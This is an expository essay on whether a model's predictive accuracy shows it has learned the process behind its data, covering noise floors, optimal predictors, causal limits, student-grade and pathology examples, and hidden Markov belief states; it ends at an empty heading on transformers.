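# Whether accurate prediction shows that a model has learned about the process behind its data

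## What it means for a model to have learned something about the process behind its data

In machine learning, a predictive model uses measurements of a case (the inputs) to estimate something else about it (the target). For example, it may use a week of weather readings to predict tomorrow's ozone level, or the opening words of a sentence to predict the next word. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, sets the rule that connects inputs to target, by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit past cases with known targets. The data-generating process is everything that produced those cases. In the ozone example, it includes the chemistry of the air, the locations of the weather stations, the faults of the instruments, and the days when nobody took a reading.

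Models can be extremely accurate even when the people who train them have little idea how the internal numbers produce the predictions. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how models work internally, often start from the seemingly obvious assumption that a model that predicts this well must have learned something true about the process behind its data. How far that is right depends on what the model is supposed to have learned.

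### The argument from accuracy

In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in chemical compounds without paying a chemist to study each one. The statistician Leo Breiman, then a consultant, had the mass spectra of 30,000 compounds of known structure. (A mass spectrum records the weights of the fragments into which a molecule breaks.) An algorithm built a decision tree from a random 25,000 of them, the training data. The other 5,000 were the test data, which the algorithm did not use. Breiman (2001) recalled in *Statistical Modeling* that the tree was right 95% of the time, both on compounds with chlorine and on compounds without it.

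Luck cannot explain such a score across 5,000 cases. Memorisation cannot explain it either, because the test compounds were not in the tree's training data. (Memorisation is a real concern when a model is scored on its training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that models trained on randomised data may memorise it and never generalise.) So the tree must have picked up some regularity that connects spectra with chlorine, and that regularity must come from how the data arise. The argument is plainly right in this case, partly because Breiman had already supplied some of the chemistry by giving the tree 1,500 yes-or-no questions that drew on the known marks of chlorine in a spectrum.

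Scoring a model takes a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. For a category the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a quantity it is the squared difference between the true value $y$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$. The average loss on the test data estimates the loss to expect on a fresh case from the same source. Squared errors depend on the units, so people often report R-squared:

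$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average target. A model without errors scores 1, and a model that always outputs the average scores 0.

Breiman turned the chlorine lesson into a general principle. He pictured nature as a black box that takes in $x$ and gives out $y$, and proposed to judge a model by feeding it the same $x$ and seeing how close its output comes to $y$. He concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the mechanism inside nature's box. His most telling evidence comes from 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting survival for everybody gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reduced this only to 17.4%. Judging by its coefficients, the important variables were 7 and 11 of the 19 available, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate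 of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everybody. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had an error rate of 12.3%, and its most important variables were 12 and 17. A forest using either of these alone had an error rate of 14.3%.

The more accurate model, the forest, had clearly found the better predictors. But variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated and can stand in for each other, so the forest's accuracy doesn't show which of them, if either, has anything to do with why patients die. It is at least debatable whether finding better predictors counts as learning about nature's mechanism.

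Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said that doing this well requires a grasp of "the underlying reality" that produced the token. He reasoned that to compress the statistics of text, a model needs to capture whatever in the world creates them, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who write it. This claim is bolder than Breiman's, which associated accuracy with information but did not say that the first implies the second. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote Sutskever's remark and call this type of intuition "natural, but not formal".

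The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that we should believe scientific theories because their success would otherwise be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this older argument to neural networks, reasoning that a network's accuracy on new cases would also be a miracle if its internal computations bore no resemblance to the structure of the world. They expect the resemblance to grow closer as models predict better, though they allow that some networks rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

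Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, set out a probabilistic form of the argument that Rowbottom and colleagues developed. Write $S$ for "the model succeeds on new cases" and $A$ for "the model captures its target". The premises are that $P(S \mid A)$ is high and $P(S \mid \text{not } A)$ is low, and the conclusion is that $P(A \mid S)$ is high. Those two premises alone don't establish the conclusion. Suppose one model in a hundred captures its target, that such a model succeeds nine times in ten, and that the rest succeed one time in ten. Then only about 8% of the successful models capture their targets. The full version therefore conditions every term on how often models in the field succeed, which limits how rare models that capture their targets can be. If half of all models succeed, and the two success rates stay the same, then half of all models must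 capture their targets. The argument then depends mostly on the premise that a model which misses its target will seldom succeed, and we can't judge that premise until we specify the target.

Many researchers assume in passing that accurate prediction shows a model has learned about the process behind its data. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025), for instance, treats accuracy on held-out survey answers as an indicator of how well a model has learned the data-generating process. Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from predictive success. *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (2017) describes the outputs of learning algorithms as "naked predictions", numbers without any account of what exists, and takes their success as a challenge to the belief that science succeeds by describing the world.

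### What a barometer can and cannot teach

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) distinguishes correlation from causation with an example that goes back to Richard Jeffrey. The mercury in a barometer falls, and soon afterwards there is a storm. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both, and the falling mercury does not contribute to the storm.

Suppose that over 100 days the pressure drops on 20, the mercury drops on the same 20, and storms follow on 15 of them. Storms occur on 4 of the other 80 days. A model whose only input is the mercury can learn that the chance of a storm is 75% after a drop and 5% otherwise, and no other function of the mercury gives better forecasts. This function is the true mapping, written P(Y|X), which is the probability of each value of the target Y given the inputs X, as fixed by the data-generating process.

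If someone pushes the mercury down by hand on a day picked at random, the model still outputs 75%. The actual chance of a storm is 19%, the rate over all 100 days, because the push does not change the air pressure. Conversely, Papineau (1978) observes that rain would have followed the drop in pressure even if the barometer had not fallen. An intervention is a change that someone makes to one part of a system from outside. The mechanism is the causal part of the data-generating process, which determines what would happen under interventions. The model has learned the true mapping in full but nothing about the mechanism.

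The model might also have learned a third thing, the system's hidden state, which is the unobserved condition that determines what the system does next. In this example, the hidden state is the pressure over the region. Pressure here is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that gives rise to the observed data. A model whose internal numbers rise and fall with the pressure may still be wrong about the tampered barometer, because its only information about the pressure comes from the mercury. A good forecast also doesn't always require the whole state. Two conditions of the atmosphere can give the same chance of a storm tomorrow but quite different weather the day after, and a model that only has to forecast tomorrow can treat them alike.

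For many purposes, the true mapping is enough. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) accepts that checking outputs against observed outcomes may be enough wherever such checks are possible, but calls for mechanisms when predicting the effects of untried interventions. The statistician David Cox made much the same distinction in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box may be the better choice for flood warnings or short-term economic forecasts. But he thought prediction without some understanding of the underlying process became more and more tentative when the available data bore only indirectly on the question, as they might when predicting how US cancer rates would change if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth.

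A model can learn the true mapping from inputs to outputs only on the data's support, the region of possible inputs that occur in the data. If the barometer readings in the records never fall below 720 millimetres, the records do not constrain the model's output at 700, and the model can be right on every test case drawn from those records but wildly wrong at 700.

Other questions stay open however many cases come in. Statisticians call a quantity identified when every process compatible with the data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer for it. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, illustrates the failure of this with a pair of processes, which in slightly adapted form run as follows (all the noise is normal, independent and centred on zero):

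- The input X feeds two unobserved variables, each equal to X/2 plus noise of variance 1. The target Y is their sum plus further noise of variance 1.
- The input X feeds a single unobserved variable, equal to X plus noise of variance 2. The target Y is that variable plus further noise of variance 1.

Y has a normal distribution with mean X and variance 3 whether there is one intermediate variable or two. So P(Y|X) can be identified from data on X and Y, at least on the support, but the number of intermediate variables and the effect of intervening on them cannot. Holding one of the two variables at zero halves the average of Y, whereas holding the single variable at zero removes the influence of X. No model trained on X and Y alone, however accurate, can distinguish the two processes.

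### Measurement and selection belong to the process

The "data-generating process" includes everything that shaped the data, not just the natural process under study, and any part of it can leave a regularity in the data. Cox's comment on Breiman mentions biases in how cases came into the sample, distorting errors of measurement, and the reasons some values are missing. If these help predict the target, a learning algorithm will tend to use them just as it uses regularities that come from nature.

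Pizzochero and Ratti show how this complicates the argument from accuracy. They trained a neural network to recognise breast cancer metastases in small image patches of lymph node tissue, using slides from one Dutch hospital. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random cancerous patch a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.98 on slides from the same hospital that were not used in training, and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently. Such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift.

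On their reading, the network had learned regularities related to both metastases and the first hospital's way of preparing slides. A test within that hospital cannot separate the two, since a model that relied on the local stain would do just as well there. They therefore deny that success on unseen cases is, by itself, evidence that a model has learned what its users care about. The second hospital is a better test, and the network mostly passed it. The drop of 0.04 does not prove that the network relied on the stain, since the second set of slides may have been harder, and the score of 0.94 suggests that most of what the network used was present at both hospitals. Other models do much worse because they rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not after the shift in question.

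A model can learn the true mapping for one hospital perfectly and, in doing so, learn partly about the hospital's laboratory. In that case, its accuracy does show that it has learned something true about the process that generated the data, though not necessarily what a pathologist wanted it to learn.

### Looking for hidden states inside a network

Accuracy is a fact about a model's outputs. To find out whether a neural network tracks a hidden state, researchers look at its activations, the numbers that its internal units take on as it processes an input. There may be thousands of them and they carry no labels, so researchers train a probe, a simple model that tries to read a chosen quantity off the activations. Shai and colleagues, for example, generated their own training data and therefore knew the hidden states behind it. They used linear regression to fit

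$$b \approx Wa + c$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, $b$ is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the possible hidden states, and $W$ and $c$ are the numbers that the regression chooses to make the squared error small.

A probe is itself a predictive model, and with enough activations to draw on, it may fit a pattern that isn't really there. To check for this, Shai and colleagues also fitted their probe on a fifth of the cases and tested it on the rest. A probe that passes such checks shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Harding, count activations as a representation of a feature only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the feature.

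A unit that seems to stand for a concept can fail the requirement of use. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) cite findings that altering such units often fails to change the output in the expected way. They also describe a single unit in an image classifier that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. They doubt that scientists will learn much about the world by matching units to things one at a time, and propose studying the behaviour of the whole model instead. This approach can, in their view, reveal P(Y|X), but causal conclusions require further assumptions.

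## Predicting school grades: what low error guarantees

*Using Data Mining to Predict Secondary School Student Performance* (Cortez and Silva, 2008) combines paper records from 2005 and 2006 at two public secondary schools in the Alentejo region of Portugal with a questionnaire about the students' families, habits and free time. The data cover 395 students in mathematics and 649 in Portuguese, with grades from 0 to 20. Freiesleben and colleagues use this dataset as the running example for their claim that a model as a whole can reveal P(Y|X).

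The target is the final maths grade. With the final Portuguese grade $x_p$ as the only input, the best-fitting straight line is

$$\hat{y} = 0.80 + 0.77\,x_p$$

Each extra point in Portuguese is associated with about three quarters of a point more in maths (95% confidence interval for the slope: 0.63 to 0.91). The fitted line has a mean squared error of 16.0 on test students. The error falls to 12.4 for a linear model with all the inputs, including age, parents' education, study time and absences, and to 8.9 for a three-layer neural network with the same inputs.

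### From low error to the true mapping

Some of that 8.9 is the network's fault and some is not. To separate the two, let $m(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$ be the average maths grade of all students with inputs $x$, where "all" means everyone the data-generating process could produce, not just the students in the records. For any model $f$,

$$Y - f(x) = \big(Y - m(x)\big) + \big(m(x) - f(x)\big)$$

Now square both sides and average over the students with inputs $x$. The first bracket gives the variance of their grades, and the second gives the squared gap between $m$ and the model. The cross term is $2\,(m(x) - f(x))$ times the average of $Y - m(x)$, which is zero because $m(x)$ is itself the average of $Y$. Averaging over all inputs then gives

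$$E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(m(X) - f(X))^2\big]$$

The first term on the right, called the noise floor, does not depend on the model $f$, so no model with these inputs can have a lower error than that. The second term is the mean squared distance between $f$ and $m$, and it is zero only if the two agree wherever data occur. So $m$ is the optimal predictor, the function of the inputs with the lowest possible expected loss.

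Since neither term can be negative, an error of 8.9 means that the mean squared distance between the network and $m$ is at most 8.9. The square root of 8.9 is about 3, so the network is typically within 3 grade points of $m$. If the noise floor were 6, the mean squared distance would be only 2.9, which corresponds to a typical distance of 1.7 grade points. People who simulate their data know the floor because they chose the noise. Here the floor is unknown, because estimating it directly would require many students with identical answers to some thirty questions. Without knowing the floor, we also can't conclude from a high error that a model is bad. The inputs may contain little information about the target, which Freiesleben and colleagues count as a scientific finding in its own right.

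Two models with the same inputs have the same noise floor, so it cancels when we subtract one model's error from the other's. The linear model with all inputs is therefore further from $m$ than the network is, by 12.4 − 8.9 = 3.5. For the one-input line, the best possible predictor is $E[Y \mid X_p]$, and the noise floor is at least as high as the network's, so the fall in error from 16.0 to 8.9 reflects both better information and better use of it. Extra information can reduce error a great deal. The best model that Cortez and Silva trained without earlier maths grades had a root mean squared error of 3.90, and adding the grades from the first two periods of the school year reduced this to 1.75.

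The guarantee is an average over students, so it is weak for unusual ones. A network that matched $m$ perfectly for 98% of students and missed it by the full 20 points for the other 2% would have a mean squared distance of only 8.0. Inputs that never occur have no weight in the average.

### Other losses have other optimal predictors

Suppose that among students with the same inputs, 30% get a 0, 30% get a 10 and 40% get a 12. The best output for such a student depends on the loss. The following table shows the best output in each of the four standard cases that Freiesleben and colleagues list.

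| Loss | Optimal predictor | Output for this student |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean of Y given X | 7.8 |
| Absolute error | Median of Y given X | 10 |
| 0-1 loss (1 if wrong, 0 if right) | Most probable value of Y given X | 12 |
| Cross-entropy | The whole distribution P(Y\|X) | 30% for 0, 30% for 10, 40% for 12 |

The median is best for absolute error because raising the guess slightly helps by the same amount for every student above it as it hurts for every student below it, so the two effects balance when half the students are on each side. Cross-entropy applies to models that output a probability $q(y)$ for each possible value, and the loss is $-\log q(y)$ for the value that actually occurs. If the true probabilities are $p(y)$, the expected loss is

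$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) + \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

This is again a noise floor plus a distance, and the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero only if $q$ equals $p$. So a model that reaches the floor under cross-entropy has learned the true mapping in full. A perfect model under squared error has learned only the mean, 7.8, a grade none of these students gets. The optimal classifier under 0-1 loss has learned even less, since its output would still be 12 if the share of students who get a 12 rose from 40% to 100%.

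### How close a test score is to the truth

Everything so far concerns expected error, whereas 8.9 is an average over a limited number of test students. For accuracy, the share of right answers, Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference. If $A$ is the true accuracy and $\hat{A}$ the accuracy on $n$ independent test cases, then

$$P\big(|\hat{A} - A| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

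Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / (2n)}$, which is 0.0136 for 10,000 cases. The measured accuracy is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence. This holds however complicated the model is and however it works inside.

With 395 cases the margin grows to 6.8 points. Squared errors on grades can in principle be as large as 400, so at this sample size the inequality only places the measured error within 27 of the true one, which is too loose to be useful. The real uncertainty is surely much smaller, because errors near 20 points must be rare, but 8.9 is still an estimate, so the bound on the distance from $m$ is also uncertain.

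The inequality also requires that nobody used the test cases to choose the model. If someone tries 1,000 models on the same 10,000 cases and reports the best, the bound must hold for all 1,000 at once, which widens the margin to 2.3 points. Above all, the test cases must come from the same distribution as the cases of interest. A test on students from two Alentejo schools in 2005–2006 gives no guarantee for students in Lisbon, or for students at the same schools after the syllabus changes.

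### Accuracy needs a baseline

If 1% of patients have a condition, a program that always outputs "healthy" is right 99% of the time. A test on 10,000 patients would show that its true accuracy is almost certainly above 97%. But the program doesn't use its inputs, so its accuracy reflects only how rare the condition is.

The results for the Portuguese students are similar. Without using earlier maths grades, Cortez and Silva predicted which students would pass maths. Guessing "pass" for everybody was right 67.1% of the time, compared with 66.3% for their neural network and 70.6% for the best of their four trained models. With the earlier grades, all four models were right between 86% and 91% of the time, but repeating each student's second-period result was right 91.9% of the time. A constant guess is therefore the least demanding baseline, and there is often a better one that is just as easy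 to compute.

For squared error, the natural baseline is to guess the average grade for every student. In Cortez and Silva's tests, this guess had a root mean squared error of 4.59, which is a mean squared error of about 21. Against that baseline, the network has an R-squared of about 0.58 and the one-input line about 0.24. These values are rough because Cortez and Silva split the data differently from Freiesleben and colleagues.

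Beating the baseline also guarantees something about the students. A constant guess at the average has an error equal to the variance of the grades, which the decomposition splits into the noise floor and the variance of $m(X)$. The noise floor is at most 8.9, because the network's error was that low. So at least 12 of the 21 units of variance must come from differences in $m$ between students with different inputs. The process that produces maths grades at these schools therefore ties them at least that closely to the questionnaire answers and the Portuguese grade.

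### Why single weights do not represent anything

The slope of 0.77 in the one-input model has an obvious meaning. Freiesleben and colleagues call a model elementwise representational if each of its parts stands for some part of the phenomenon, as the masses do in Newton's model of the Earth and the Moon. Räz (2024) explains in *ML interpretability* that linear models are easy to read because the contributions of the inputs add up, and the same change in an input has the same effect on the output whatever the input's starting value.

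Neither is true of the neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or do nothing, depending on the other weights. Different weights can also produce the same function. Doubling the constant and all the weights leading into a hidden unit, and halving all the weights leading out of it, leaves every prediction unchanged. So does swapping two units of the same layer along with their connections. Even someone who knew $m$ exactly could therefore not work out what any particular weight should be.

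Training can make it even less likely that each unit stands for one thing. Dropout, a common technique that Freiesleben and colleagues mention, has this effect. It makes the network more robust by switching off random units during training, so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them.

One could use only models whose parts are readable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that a readable model can usually predict about as well as an accurate black box. Freiesleben and colleagues would prefer the readable model when one is available, but they think it can be hard to find, and that interpreting one that fits poorly leads to unreliable conclusions. The one-input line, for example, is readable but misses the variation in maths grades among students with the same Portuguese grade.

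### Reading a property off the whole model

Their alternative is to treat the network as a single function that approximates $m$, and to calculate the quantity of interest from it. The original 2022 version of the paper lays this out in five steps. (The version published in 2024 merges the second and third.)

1. **State the question as a quantity.** An educator wants to know how language skills relate to maths skills. In terms of the data, this becomes $E[Y \mid X_p = x_p]$, the average maths grade of students with a given Portuguese grade.
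2. **Check that the optimal predictor could answer it.** Here $m$ takes all the inputs, while the question mentions only one. But $E[Y \mid X_p] = E[m(X) \mid X_p]$, because averaging the group averages gives the overall average. So $m$ answers the question, provided that we also know how the other inputs vary among students with the same Portuguese grade.
3. **Turn the calculation into a recipe for any model.** Replacing $m$ with a model $f$ gives $E[f(X) \mid X_p = x_p]$. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a recipe a property descriptor. It has to be continuous, so that a model close to $m$ gives an answer close to the truth. This particular one, drawn as a curve over all Portuguese grades, is the conditional partial dependence plot.
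4. **Estimate the answer from data.** For each Portuguese grade, average the network's predictions over the students who have it. Since few students have very low or very high grades, Freiesleben and colleagues added six copies of the data in which they shifted every Portuguese grade by 1, 2 or 3 points up or down. They justify this by the day-to-day variation in students' performance and the inconsistency of teachers' marking.
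5. **Quantify the uncertainty.** One part is estimation error, which comes from averaging over a limited number of students. The other is model error, which comes from using the network in place of $m$. Retraining the network on resampled data and recalculating the curve shows how much it varies.

The guarantee from low error also applies to the third step. Averaging cannot increase a mean squared distance, so across students the network's curve is at least as close to the true curve as the network is to $m$. It will often be closer, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

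In the resulting plot, the expected maths grade rises with the Portuguese grade between about 8 and 17 and is roughly flat outside that range. The 95% confidence bands are narrow in the middle and widen at both ends, and most of their width comes from model error. The curve may therefore be flat at the ends for reasons unrelated to the students. Very few of them scored below 8 in Portuguese, and none scored 3, so the curve at 3 shows only what the network predicts for students whose Portuguese grades Freiesleben and colleagues lowered to 3.

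Even the narrow part of the bands assumes that the learning algorithm would produce $m$ on average if training were repeated on many fresh data sets. The 2022 version describes this assumption as strong and untestable. Retraining shows how much the networks differ from one another, but the bands will not show an error if all the networks err in the same direction. Resampling the same few hundred students may also understate the variation between fresh samples.

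One could answer this question without the network, as Freiesleben and colleagues concede, by averaging the actual maths grades of students with each Portuguese grade. Using a network makes more sense when someone has already trained a good model on data that others cannot get, or when inputs are plentiful and targets are expensive to measure. Other descriptors provide information that a simple average cannot. To compute conditional feature importance, one scrambles the Portuguese grade while preserving its relation to the other inputs, then measures how much worse the predictions become. The 90% confidence interval for the loss of accuracy excludes zero, which suggests that the Portuguese grade contains information about the maths grade that the rest of the questionnaire does not.

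A careless version of the same calculation might pair a Portuguese grade of 19 with the answers of a student who is failing everything. The result would describe only the network. It may help an engineer who is looking for faults, but it is no guide to real students, because there may be none like that. Watson (2022) complains in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* that people who demand faithful explanations often don't say whether they mean faithful to the model or to the data-generating process.

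### The result is an association

The curve describes which grades go together. It does not show that tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths, because different mechanisms can produce the same P(Y|X). Freiesleben and colleagues make the same point about a student with 6 absences and a poor maths grade. The network predicts a better grade if the number of absences drops to 3, but that could be because missing lessons lowers grades or because students who miss lessons are already struggling.

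Watson recounts a more dangerous case, in which a neural network predicted deaths among pneumonia patients better than all its competitors but predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma. This was correct for the data because doctors knew that such patients were in danger and sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. If a hospital used the predictions to decide who needs intensive care, it could leave these patients without the treatment that had made the predictions correct.

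Causal conclusions are possible with further assumptions. The ordinary partial dependence plot averages over the other inputs of all students, not just those with the same Portuguese grade. It gives the average causal effect of the Portuguese grade if the model is optimal and if the other inputs account for all common causes of the two grades and are not themselves affected by the Portuguese grade. But low error is not evidence for the second condition. Support for it has to come from experiments or from knowledge of how students learn.

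### Do such models only predict?

Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022) put the philosophical question in the title of a journal issue they edited, *Minds and Machines Special Issue: Machine Learning: Prediction Without Explanation?* Freiesleben and colleagues attribute to Alisa Bokulich and others the view that machine-learning models are suitable only for prediction, because their parameters are instruments with no meaning of their own. The symmetries of the network's weights support this premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because we can learn about students from the conditional partial dependence plot without assigning a meaning to any weight.

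Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, rejects the idea that opacity is the main obstacle to understanding and begins with a model from outside machine learning. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. We learn the same thing from this model whether we run it with coins or in software. It shows how mild preferences could produce segregation, but it explains segregation in real cities only if there is evidence that such preferences drive people's moves. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

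Three neural networks, all about equally opaque, illustrate the point:

- **Melanoma.** A network classifies photographs of moles. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer, so the network can help explain why a doctor should take a biopsy.
- **Future disease.** A network called Deep Patient, trained on the records of some 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical problems. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that routine check-ups include the test for diabetes, so that having had the test reveals little. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the development of disease.
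- **Sexual orientation.** Given five photographs per person from dating sites, a network could tell a gay man from a straight man in 91% of pairs, and did so for 83% of pairs of women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that traces orientation to hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have no bearing on that theory.

The third network's high accuracy is good evidence that photographs on dating sites contain information about orientation, but almost no evidence about hormones. Sullivan is surely right that the three cases differ in their outside evidence rather than in how well anyone understands the weights. Still, collecting that evidence requires some idea of what the model does. Räz argues that we can understand how a model's predictions relate to the world only if we first know something about how those predictions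 behave, and the objection about grooming depended on that kind of knowledge.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan's comparison with Schelling's checkerboard makes machine-learning models sound more explanatory than they are. Schelling proposed a mechanism but lacked data, whereas a network is trained on data without a proposed mechanism. Jensen thinks the obstacle to understanding is mechanism uncertainty, meaning that we don't know which causes lie behind the dependencies the model has found. This fits the school grades better than link uncertainty does, because the network's test error already links it to P(Y|X) for students like those in the sample, without further evidence. But students who do well in Portuguese might do well in maths because they read the problems more easily, or because parents who help with one subject help with the other,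 and the error of 8.9 is compatible with both.

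## Predicting a hidden Markov process: why the best predictor tracks hidden states

Unlike a student's questionnaire, which arrives all at once, text, weather readings and many other data arrive one item at a time, and the next item often depends on an unobserved condition, called the hidden state. For such sequences, accuracy can guarantee more than closeness to an average. A perfect predictor must use all the information in the past that helps predict the future, and in simple cases this amounts to the exact probability of each possible hidden state, given the past.

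### Updating a belief about the hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a machine with a set of hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state (or stays where it is), with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with the Zero-One-Random process, which produces strings of the form 01R01R, where each R is a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. It has three states:

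- In S0, the machine emits 0 and moves to S1.
- In S1, it emits 1 and moves to SR.
- In SR, it emits 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each and moves to S0.

Suppose an observer knows these rules but starts watching at a random moment. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities that the machine is in each hidden state. It starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), in the order S0, S1, SR.

Now the machine emits a 1. It may have been in S1, which always emits 1, or in SR, which emits 1 half the time. The first case has probability 1/3 and leaves the machine in SR. The second has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and leaves it in S0. Dividing each probability by their total, 1/2, gives the new belief (1/3, 0, 2/3).

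If a 0 comes next, either the machine was in S0 (probability 1/3) and is now in S1, or it was in SR and the coin landed on 0 (probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3), and it is now in S0. The two cases are equally likely, so the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0).

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row, then the belief after seeing $x$ is

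$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to $x$ before seeing it.

Someone who cares only about the next symbol could ignore many of these distinctions:

| Symbols seen | Belief over (S0, S1, SR) | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the symbol after next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
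| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, then 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |

All three beliefs give even odds for the next symbol but different odds for the one after it. The observer knows the state for certain after at most three symbols, and from then on only the value of each R is uncertain.

### Why an optimal predictor needs these distinctions

It may seem odd that a model trained only to predict the next symbol should learn anything about later ones. But the probability of a whole future is a product of next-symbol probabilities:

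$$P(x_1, x_2, x_3 \mid \text{past}) = P(x_1 \mid \text{past})\;P(x_2 \mid \text{past}, x_1)\;P(x_3 \mid \text{past}, x_1, x_2)$$

and so on for longer futures. A model that reaches the noise floor under cross-entropy gives the right next-symbol probabilities after every history that occurs. It therefore also gives the right probabilities for entire futures.

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries forward only a fixed-length list of numbers. If two histories lead to the same list, the network will make the same predictions after both, whatever symbols follow. If the histories imply different futures, some of those predictions must be wrong. So a perfect recurrent predictor must have different internal numbers after "1, 0" and after "0, 1", even though the next symbol is a coin toss in both cases.

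In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved general theorems of this kind about every possible way of sorting histories into groups. They treat two histories as equivalent if every future, of any length, has the same probability after both, and they call each group of equivalent histories a causal state. Knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire past. The causal state is therefore a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that loses no information about the future.

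They also proved that any other grouping that predicts equally well can only subdivide the causal states, because merging histories with different futures always adds uncertainty. In the Zero-One-Random process, for example, "1, 0" and "0, 1" are equally common ways to begin. The chance that the symbol after next is a 1 is 3/4 after "1, 0" and 0 after "0, 1", so an observer who confuses the two has to put it at 3/8. That leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty about this symbol, against an average of 0.41 bits for an observer who keeps them apart. The causal states are therefore the smallest summary that predicts as well as possible, and the only one of that size, apart from differences over histories with probability zero.

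These theorems assume a process with discrete symbols and time steps, whose statistics don't change over time. They also assume that the predictor knows the exact probabilities, sees only the sequence's own past, and has to predict the whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that someone who wants to predict only the next few symbols can merge histories whose predictions differ only after that, and will do just as well with a simpler summary. For instance, a model of a board game may keep only the information it needs to predict the next move.

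The argument is weaker for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer doesn't have to compress the past into one list of numbers, because an operation called attention gives it access to earlier symbols at each position. It could discard a distinction at one position and recompute it at the next. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

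### Different machines can produce the same sequence

Even a perfect predictor need not track the state of the machine that produced the data. Suppose the machine behind the Zero-One-Random process picks R at random while in S0, stores it, and emits it two steps later. This machine has five states, because S1 and SR each come in two versions, one for each stored value. Its output has the same probabilities as before.

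In the five-state machine, the hidden state determines R, but no observer can know R in advance because none of the earlier output depends on the stored value. An optimal predictor would track the machine's position in its cycle and still assign even odds to R. An intervention that flips the stored value changes R in the five-state machine, but the three-state machine has no stored value to flip.

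Ay and Crutchfield (2004), in *Reductions of Hidden Information Sources*, describe the extreme case, a generator whose hidden state is the entire future sequence. It reads off one symbol after another, and with suitable starting probabilities it can produce any process. Ay and Crutchfield also show that the choice of generator is less arbitrary than this suggests. One can reduce a given generator by first removing internal distinctions that don't affect its output, then removing whatever is redundant for optimal prediction. For several classes of process, the result is equivalent to the causal states and the transitions between them.

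The probabilities of the observed sequence thus determine the causal states, but not the machine that produced the sequence. To conclude that the real machine looks like the reduced one, we have to assume that the real machine has no more parts than its output requires. The name "causal state" doesn't support that conclusion. Shalizi and Crutchfield say that they use causation in the weakest sense available, Hume's, in which one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first, and they relax "always" to a fixed probability. A falling barometer could count as a cause of storms in this sense if the record contained only barometer readings and the weather.

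### The first test in transformers

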